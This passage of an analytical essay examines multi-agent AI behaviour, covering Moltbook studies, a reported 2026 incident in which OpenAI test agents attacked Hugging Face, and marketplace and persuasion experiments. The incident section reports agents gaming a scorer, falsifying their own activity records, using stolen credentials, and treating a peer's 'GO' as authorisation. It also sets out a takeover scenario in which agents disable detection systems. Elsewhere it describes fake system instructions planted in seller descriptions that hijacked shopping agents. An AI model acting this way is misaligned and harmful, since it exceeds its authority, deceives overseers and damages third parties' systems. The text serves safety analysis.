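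A change of schedule has a similar effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the prescribed interval between visits dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. An agent that followed the instructions exactly, with ten gaps of four hours and then 40 of 30 minutes, would have a coefficient of about 1.2.

Agents also don't have to post on every visit. If an agent posts with probability p on each visit, its coefficient is √(1 − p) in the long run. To stay below 0.5, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on half its visits scores about 0.71 and counts as unclear, even if its owner never intervenes.

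Data from a longer period support the same conclusion. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, and 99 had irregular timing. Their median gaps between posts or comments were under four minutes, and often under one, which no person could keep up for weeks. This shows that irregular timing needn't come from someone typing prompts. The analysis doesn't directly test Li's method, though, because it counts comments as well as posts. A script that runs automatically can also still carry out a person's plan.

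Most of these errors make scheduled agents look human-influenced, so 54.8% is probably too high. Li cites better evidence against the viral posts: Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on the site. Because the database was open, an outsider could also have written any early post. Even an agent that nobody prompts is autonomous only in a limited sense, since its owner can write its personality and the site's operators suggest the topics.

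### Upvotes and stated personalities

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month. For each agent with upvotes, they calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for agents with the highest karma, a running score of the approval an agent has received, and fell to about 35% by the middle of the ranking. The researchers conclude that agents post more after a reward, which could support critics' worry that agents will chase attention.

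Chance alone accounts for part of this pattern. If an agent writes three posts and each is equally likely to be its most popular, the share of its posts that come after the most popular one is two-thirds, one-third or zero, which averages one-third. For n posts the average is (n − 1)/2n, which approaches one-half as n grows. An agent with three or four posts would therefore average about 35% by chance, and only the most popular agents clearly exceed the baseline. Their 60% could also have a simpler cause, because an agent that keeps posting for longer has more time to collect karma, whether or not votes affect its posting.

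Feng and colleagues also used embedding similarity to compare agents' posts with their descriptions of themselves. Among 9,214 agents with a usable description and at least three posts, 71% wrote posts that were less like their description after their most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

The drop is substantial, but upvotes may not have caused it. Similarity also fell steadily over agents' first seven days in a separate analysis that ignored votes, and the study had no comparison group of similar agents without a popular post. Mass token minting may also have contributed. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 near-identical posts in a code format for creating a Moltbook cryptocurrency, and such posts make up 57% of the dataset. An agent that introduced itself in January and minted tokens in February would seem to have drifted from its personality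 even if nobody had upvoted it.

The agents' writing showed little of the personality in their descriptions, so there was little for them to drift from. Feng and colleagues paired posts with the descriptions of random other agents and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these mismatched pairs exceeded. When paired with their own agent's description, only 5.8% of posts exceeded it, barely more than chance, compared with 11% of comments.

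Upvotes on Moltbook don't retrain the models behind the agents. They could influence an agent only through what it reads about its earlier posts, or through an owner who notices what is popular and changes the agent's instructions. Training that directly rewards engagement could have a much stronger effect.

### Shallow conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Most posts received no comments. Among those that did, the median wait for the first comment was 55 seconds, and in 86% of the threads no comment received a reply. In 91% of threads the original author never came back to comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% for similar measures on human platforms.

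De Marzo and colleagues found somewhat deeper threads, with only 13% of those they examined completely flat. But they looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments, while the typical thread in the other study had two commenters. Even in the larger discussions, the longest chain of replies was usually about three comments long and barely grew as more agents joined.

Li estimated that the influence of a human prompt in such chains has a "half-life" of 0.58 replies, against 0.72 for threads that autonomous agents started. The estimate is based on word counts. Posts from human-influenced accounts averaged 119 words, and replies two levels down averaged 16. A short reply can still take up the idea in a long post, so these figures are weak evidence of influence.

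Many conversations never developed because, until about 1 March, the checklist that agents followed on each visit had no step for checking replies to their own posts. The general instructions encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but the checklist didn't include upvoting either, and 97% of comments received no upvotes. Direct changes to the rules often had a large effect. After Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. After a new checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%.

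These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, and the researchers had only four days of data after the new checklist appeared. The checklist also asked agents to reply to comments, which had no visible effect in that time. Still, the results suggest that people do not entirely lose control of such networks. Whoever edits Moltbook's instructions can change the behaviour of thousands of agents within hours, without their owners' approval. The owners therefore have little control over the network, while the site's operators, or an intruder who gained access to the file, could control much of what the agents do.

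The communities also resembled each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the 863 communities with enough posts covered nearly all the topics. AI and technology was the most common topic in 80% of the communities, including the one for philosophy, and the travel community had no posts about travel.

This could be an early sign of the cultural narrowing that critics predict, but the instructions could also explain it. Every example post in them used the "general" community, and agents had little reason to look for a more suitable one. The underlying models may also write alike even without a forum. Li found slightly less variety of topics after the shutdown than before, but the mix of agents had also changed.

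### Human-like totals

In aggregate, Moltbook looks much more like a human forum. De Marzo and colleagues analysed 4.2 million posts over eight months and found that a few attracted enormous discussions while most got little attention, as on Reddit. Commenting also slowed much as earlier research had found on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

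Upvotes were the main exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes are proportional to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so the larger discussion has only about six times as many. A general reluctance to upvote can't explain this, because it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in small and large discussions. The researchers also ruled out downvotes, the poster's popularity and several other causes, and they consider the mechanism an open question.

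Similar totals can come from different behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the regularities to agents that follow majorities and favour content that is already popular. A simple program that copied whatever was popular could produce the same sort of inequality without understanding the content. The curves also can't settle Li's question, though De Marzo and colleagues think there was far too much activity for people to have directed each interaction.

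### Norms and conventions

Agents on Moltbook seemed to develop some shared habits. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts in 189 of the larger communities and used a language model to classify whether each group followed a clear norm. By this measure, 69% of the communities had at least one group that did. When token-minting posts flooded the site, agents in other communities objected. Of the 886 posts that discussed the flood, 305 were complaints, including one about a feed full of code.

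It is hard to know where these habits came from. A recurring type of post may spread because agents imitate each other, or it may come from shared instructions or one owner with many accounts. Hostile comments were more common under hostile posts (13.7%) than under other posts (3.6%), but the topic could have provoked both the hostile posts and the hostile comments.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems because researchers decide which models take part and what they see. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that populations of language models formed shared conventions and collective biases. This is relevant to the claim that tests of individual agents can miss failures of a network. De Marzo and colleagues group the experiment with studies of structured tasks, in contrast to Moltbook, where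 agents have no common objective. The experiment makes it more plausible that agents on an open forum could settle on conventions by themselves, but it can't show whether agents on Moltbook did.

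## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Nobody told the agents to meet or to attack anyone, so the case is better evidence of what agents do together without direction than Moltbook, where it is often unclear whether a person prompted a post.

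Two accounts came out on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its own investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details.

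### From a test to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public models. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

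Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified weakness can't yield the flag in 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

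The agents soon worked out a shortcut to the correct flags, which they could have submitted to pass the test. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive it anyway. Some learned to falsify parts of their own activity records. METR found at least 96 falsified records among about 1,300, and all the falsifications it noticed were small tests.

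The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped its data would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the open internet and shared them. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. By the afternoon, an agent could run its own commands on those servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

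At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the attack, so it can't have stopped them because of it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### When people noticed

Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack.

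| Date in 2026 | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use a message board, and sees instances of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | After heavy agent traffic crashes the shared software service, OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilds the service, which also erases the board, and restarts its tests. |
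| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacts it as a customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. It then finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role. |

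Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. But the responders on 27 June did know about it. Unlike the person overseeing ten fast agents, OpenAI's staff had weeks to respond, yet they let the tests continue after seeing the agents communicate.

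Speed mattered once the attack had begun. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

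OpenAI has software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation, so they may do less well on a new kind of incident. An alert also has to lead to action, which the one on 27 June did not. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough on 11 July if an alert had come with the first break-in. By METR's reconstruction, the agents first read Hugging Face's files at about 04:40 but could not run commands there until about 16:00.

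### Delegation without authority

On 9 July, a new agent appeared on the board with the same task as the agent that had started it, but a much larger budget. The older agent gave the new one its notes and let it take over the research. The new agent became the board's most prominent coordinator. It split the effort to deceive the scorer into projects and assigned them to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others.

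METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share started closer to 20% and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found 9 that had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%, or about 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents.

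By these numbers, the coordinating agent was an influential organiser but far from in command. Other agents sent about 90% of the assignments. METR classified messages by keyword and found that explicit coordination, such as assignments, plans and vetoes, made up only about 5% of those it could categorise, excluding files. More than half shared information or ideas, and about another quarter were questions and requests. The coordinating agent sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents directed most of that work.

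No agent on the board had any authority to delegate, yet some treated messages from others as permission. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, reasoning that it now had authorisation. It had raised the right objection but dropped it when a peer told it to proceed, which is different from the unquestioning obedience that Tomašev and his co-authors worry about.

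The agents had a procedure resembling human approval, in which one announced a plan and waited for vetoes. It sometimes worked. One agent that wanted to email the owner of a dataset asked the board first, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). In another case, an agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and proceeded when none came. The reviewers were other agents on the same board, most of which took part in the attack.

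Some assignments put the agents' own tasks at risk. The coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could crash their runs. Several runs ended this way. One agent agreed to stop early although it had a very large budget left, reasoning that its chance of success might already be close to zero.

The sacrifices are less dramatic given that many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having seen the flag by illegitimate means. An agent that still hoped to pass could be more careful. For example, the agent that first proposed a certain type of experiment backed out of a more ambitious version because it judged the risk to its own task too high. But the volunteers who expected to be disqualified were wrong, because any agent that knew its flag could have passed by submitting it.

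### What the network added

METR believes the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. One of these was impossible in principle for a lone agent, because the scorer runs only after an agent has submitted its answer and stopped working. The agent therefore can't study its own scoring and then use what it learns. With the board, an agent could arrange for information about its scoring to reach agents that were still running, and the group learned a little about the scorer this way.

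The board also preserved agents' knowledge after they had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the software service, according to OpenAI's technical report. Testing only one agent in a single run would not reveal this.

It is less clear how much the network mattered to the attack itself. A single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. In May, another agent had already used a Hugging Face credential from the open internet to search for a file it needed. Having many agents also raises the odds that one of them finds a weakness, whether or not they communicate.

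A hypothetical example shows how sharing discoveries can help agents beyond the effect of their number. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain discovery. The chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, even if the agents are isolated. If the break-in needs two such discoveries, independent of each other, an isolated agent has to make both itself, so the chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is only about 0.12%. If the agents share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries, and the chance rises to 0.7 × 0.7, or about 49%. The real attack also combined discoveries by different agents, because the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was not the one that had found the credentials.

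The network also hindered the agents. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and accidentally impersonated one another. The agent that started the board passed the mistaken belief about the scorer to the coordinating agent, which built projects for hundreds of others around it. This resembles the conformity bias on the Gradient Institute's list, though agents that read the ExploitGym paper could have made the same mistake alone. METR concedes that the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period it studied, and that it can't tell how much of their coordination helped them.

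To measure the network's contribution, researchers would have to run the same models on the same tasks with and without a board. OpenAI has reported a different comparison. After the incident, it tested how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests that much of the danger came from how OpenAI had set up each agent, which is also a risk with single agents.

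### Why nearly all of them joined

METR reports that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Of all the agents that ever used the board, about 58% took part (700 of 1,200). If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", the attackers were 3.5% of the total. Most of the others never used the board, so they can't be counted as having refused. METR also defined taking part broadly enough to include searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials, and some agents may have helped only briefly.

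The 533 were an unusual group. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents discussed at most about 213 tasks there, including no more than about 15 of the 700 that a model had solved before. Agents with one of those 700 tasks rarely turned up, and those that did had often used a very large amount of reasoning and had already begun to look for ways around the rules. Such agents are more likely to join an attack than agents chosen at random, even if they don't influence each other.

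Nearly all of the attackers also ran on the same research model, so similar behaviour is to be expected. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the limits of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough comparison. In METR's main set of records, 1,074 of the agents that had used the board ran on the research model and 122 on Sol. If about 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then 35 of the Sol agents on the board (29%) joined the attack, compared with 62% of those on the research model. The difference may partly reflect budgets or starting times, but it suggests that the model mattered and that contact with the board was not enough to make every agent join.

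Peer influence is harder to isolate. About 20% of agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face until one of them confirmed that it could read the company's files. The share then rose to over 90% within hours. The agents' training and tasks did not change in that time, so something they learned from the board must have caused the increase. But the news that Hugging Face was open to attack may have been enough, without any pressure from other agents.

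The investigators had an AI classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. Each agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. Most of these agents seem to have joined because the attack looked useful for their own problem, though peers influenced the decision in some cases. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part.

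All three explanations are probably partly right, but the records can't show how much each contributed. An experimenter could test this by giving some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, putting both groups on copies of the board, and varying whether the messages show other agents joining or refusing.

Some agents refused, though neither OpenAI nor METR gives a total. OpenAI quotes two that called the attack clearly unethical or recognised it as hacking and stayed out, and METR describes another that recognised it as malicious. Up to 53 of the 533 agents did not quickly join, but some of these may have been busy with something else. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried. One wrote that there was no user to notify. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, which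 would give a stuck agent another option.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the period they would study, which ended on 13 July, and their agreement covered seven questions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI did not pay the investigators but gave them free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

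OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited the public version to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning; the private version had over 100. METR says that, except where noted, the public version omits nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its claims.

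The findings depended heavily on which records OpenAI provided. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records that OpenAI had selected, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. They did not learn that agents had successfully falsified their own records until the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. That set was close to complete, as the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in it. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, they would have published without one of their most important findings.

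The investigators could not read everything, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not plainly describe this as deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed. The estimates of who joined, why they joined and who assigned work depend on this analysis. The count of over 70,000 messages and files is more reliable, because it comes mostly from searching for fixed patterns in the text.

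Critics complain that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost nothing from the agents' reasoning and doesn't explain what employees were thinking. The company's shorter article does quote the agents, so the lack of explanation about employees is the more serious complaint. The technical report says on-call staff saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, but gives no reason. METR's agreement did not allow it to examine this decision. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

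### Ordinary cheating or a step towards takeover

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR disagrees, because in its sample of 100 agents, about 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. OpenAI and METR differ partly in emphasis, since most agents wanted both, and OpenAI agrees that concern about the scorer kept many of them going after they had the flag. The motive matters for safety because a stolen answer spoils one task, while a way to deceive the scorer could spoil every task that depends on it.

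OpenAI blames the incident on agents cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting each other's goals. It has extended its monitoring, and is isolating its test systems more strictly and teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It calls the incident a "warning shot", but some critics think the company still treats it as a set of ordinary engineering problems.

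Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion, speaking only for herself. About six months before the attack, there were cases in which single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such agents could disable the systems meant to find them and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of it, and later of governments that had come to depend on its models.

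"Halfway" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring it. The agents in July were trying to get high test scores and made little effort to hide from people. The kind of takeover she describes would require them to pursue a shared aim for months and conceal it from their developers. Her argument does have some support, because after 13 July later agents found the board and adopted methods that earlier agents had developed. An operation might therefore outlast the agents that began it, even if each agent runs for only a few days.

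OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of such training. A model trained to be a good teammate may help any agent that resembles one, and describe this in words it learned from people, without feeling loyalty. The agents' reasoning mentions peers, altruism and sacrifice, and METR itself writes of "peer altruism", which makes it easy to treat the agents as people. Some readers of Cotra's argument suspect that the agents were only trying very hard to complete a task, and that messages and concealment were useful for it. That fits most of the attack, and the training in teamwork could explain why some agents gave up their own tasks. Describing the agents as a rebellious swarm also draws attention away from the people at OpenAI who knew about the message board in June and let the test continue.

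## Experiments on agents that compete for speed, sales and attention

Stock markets had fast automated competitors long before language models existed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, their reactions to one another helped US prices collapse and recover within minutes. Traders had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the US futures regulator CFTC, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that traders who exploit price differences between markets then spread the disruption within minutes by moving to other exchanges.

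According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 9,000 in the next. If other programs then pass those contracts back and forth and volume doubles, it sells 18,000, even though there are no new buyers. Together the programs make prices fall faster, even though each follows its own rule correctly.

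The CFTC and the stock market regulator SEC concluded in their joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that the large sale set off the crash and that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made it worse. Many traders then withdrew, and with few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. But the economists Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues later found that the high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern as prices fell. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

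The fall in futures ended when the exchange's software automatically halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover once trading resumed. In June 2010 the SEC approved a similar rule for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes whenever a price moved by 10% within five minutes. Limits on how far a price can move replaced this rule from 2013. Price alone can trigger a trading halt, so it works even if nobody yet understands what the programs are doing.

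### A simulated market for takeaway food and repairs

Speed can also matter in markets where agents negotiate in words. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which an assistant agent shops for each customer and a service agent sells for each business. The fictional businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other.

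A purchase takes four steps, and all messages go through a central server:

1. The assistant searches a catalogue and receives a list of businesses.
2. It sends some of them questions, for example about prices or parking.
3. The service agents answer and send proposals with items and prices.
4. The assistant pays for one of the proposals.

The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The assistants ran on models from several companies, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and smaller models that anyone can download.

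To score a purchase, the researchers subtracted its price from its value to the customer. This value was twice the average price of the items, or zero if anything the customer had asked for was missing. In an invented example, a customer wants a plate of flautas and live music. Flautas cost $11 on average, so a meal of flautas with live music is worth $22.

| Restaurant | Proposal arrives after | Price | Live music | Customer's gain |
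|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | $14 | yes | $8 |
| B | 2 seconds | $8 | no | −$8 |
| C | 5 seconds | $10 | yes | $12 |

An assistant that accepts the first proposal buys from A and gives up the $4 it would have gained by waiting four seconds. C can't win this customer by cutting its price, because the assistant has already paid by the time C answers. But B could get the order by answering in half a second, even though it doesn't have what the customer wants. Restaurants in such a market would therefore gain more from spending money on faster replies than on better food.

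Assistants in the experiment tended to accept the first proposal. According to *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the study, GPT-4o chose the first restaurant proposal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7%. The lowest rate Bansal and colleagues mention is 60%, for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors; it chose the third proposal in 13.3% of cases. They estimate that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

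That ratio is very uncertain. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices in each market. Sonnet would then have chosen the first proposal 14 times and the third once, and a single different choice would have cut the ratio from 14 to 6.5. GPT-4.1's ratio for contractors is 4.5, well outside the stated range. The preference for first proposals is probably real, because an assistant that picked at random among three proposals would choose the first at least 9 times out of 15 only about 3% of the time.

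It is less clear whether the assistants turned down better offers. Bansal and colleagues write that even superior late proposals are effectively excluded, but they don't describe a test in which the late proposal was better. A related test of whether assistants favour businesses at the top of the search results used three identical businesses. If the proposals were also equally good, the assistants lost nothing by taking the first.

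Other results from the same market suggest that the habit can be nearly harmless. When the researchers gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved close to the highest possible gains for their customers. That would be hard if the assistants often passed over much better proposals, though they could have compared prices by message first.

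Longer lists of businesses led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and accepted early proposals from them. Long lists may also confuse the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it was shown, and its customers still did worse with more results.

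Some businesses can win sales with false claims instead of speed. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors to some business descriptions. They also added fake system instructions to choose a particular restaurant. These instructions diverted all payments by assistants running on GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every tactic.

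The simulation did not include an actual race for speed, because its businesses never learned that fast replies win sales. Accepting the first proposal is also a habit of the individual buyer, and it would exist even if humans ran the restaurants. A network effect would appear only if many sellers adapted to many such buyers. A platform could prevent this by holding all proposals for, say, ten seconds and delivering them together. In the example, C would then have a chance to win the customer, much as a trading halt gives slow traders time to act.

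### What newer models do with a first offer

Delivering offers together helps only if the agent compares them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested this by asking 28 models to book hotels. Each model chose between two or three options shown together, based on 179 real hotels in New York. Kireyev showed every set in two orders to separate a preference for a hotel from a preference for its position.

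Five small models chose the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases. The other 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose based on the hotels' characteristics, and most weighed price against quality. This fits the idea that capable models can compare offers but sometimes don't wait for them, although Kireyev did not vary the timing of the offers.

The models' preferences varied widely. GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night, while those of Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393 on the same tasks. Kireyev also estimated how much extra each model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale. The estimate was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family. Hotels competing for agents that run on GPT-5.4 would therefore do best to cut prices, while those competing for agents that run on Nano would gain more from better reviews,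 even unearned ones.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the influence of marketing cues on agents in money. If a "bestseller" badge lets a seller charge $5 more without losing sales to an agent, the badge is worth $5. The study found that agents respond to some cues but not others, in a different pattern from humans. They also strongly favor the first option, so a platform should probably shuffle offers even when they arrive together.

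First offers can also influence later prices in bargaining. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), buyers and sellers posted prices in a shared market, and the first price affected the other side's opening offers, even though that side was free to start anywhere. The effect seems to have limits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated contracts between suppliers and buyers. When the supplier made the first offer, the correlation between the opening and final payments was 0.38 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and for quantities it was only 0.16. Buyers' opening offers had a stronger influence.

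Training can reduce the problem. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller agent negotiated only with the buyer whose opening bid, $10.50, was slightly higher than the other two. It never discovered that another buyer had a budget of $40.11, compared with $25.40 for the one it chose. After training, the agent first tested all three buyers with a price of $34.99, and one raised its bid from $10.45 to $18. These are single transcripts, but they suggest that language models can avoid this habit.

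All of these studies took place in laboratories. Anthropic's Project Deal involved real goods, but it compared strong models with weak ones, not fast replies with slow ones. Commercial shopping agents would be a better test, because the sellers they deal with have money at stake and can adapt.

### Training models to win an audience

Microsoft's agents did not change during the experiment, but El and Zou (2025) trained the models in *Moloch's Bargain* on what an audience liked and measured whether the models became less honest. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, in which Moloch stands for competition that pushes everyone toward results nobody wants.

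El and Zou studied three tasks. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for a product from a real Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a short campaign speech from a candidate's biography. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. They instructed the model to stay true to the source in every task. Each task used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

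Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with short biographies. Two of the example biographies in the paper are of film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each audience member read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose the message they preferred.

The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. The model writes two messages about the same source, each with some reasoning before it.
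2. The audience votes. Suppose the first message wins by 12 votes to 8.
3. The researchers discard the second message.
4. They train the model to make the first message, and the reasoning behind it, more likely.

In the last step, training minimises the loss −log π(m | a), where π(m | a) is the probability that the model produces the winning message m from the source a. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 2.3 to 0.7, whether or not the message is true.

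The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what all 20 people thought of the two messages. It adds the term −log π(t | a, m₁, m₂) to the loss for each person's comment t. The model can therefore learn which part of a message people liked as well as which message won.

This can teach a model to invent facts. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that the detail was invented. If such a detail wins votes, training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones, even if the first appeared by chance. Upvotes on Moltbook don't directly change a model's behavior in this way.

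### Small gains and uneven harm

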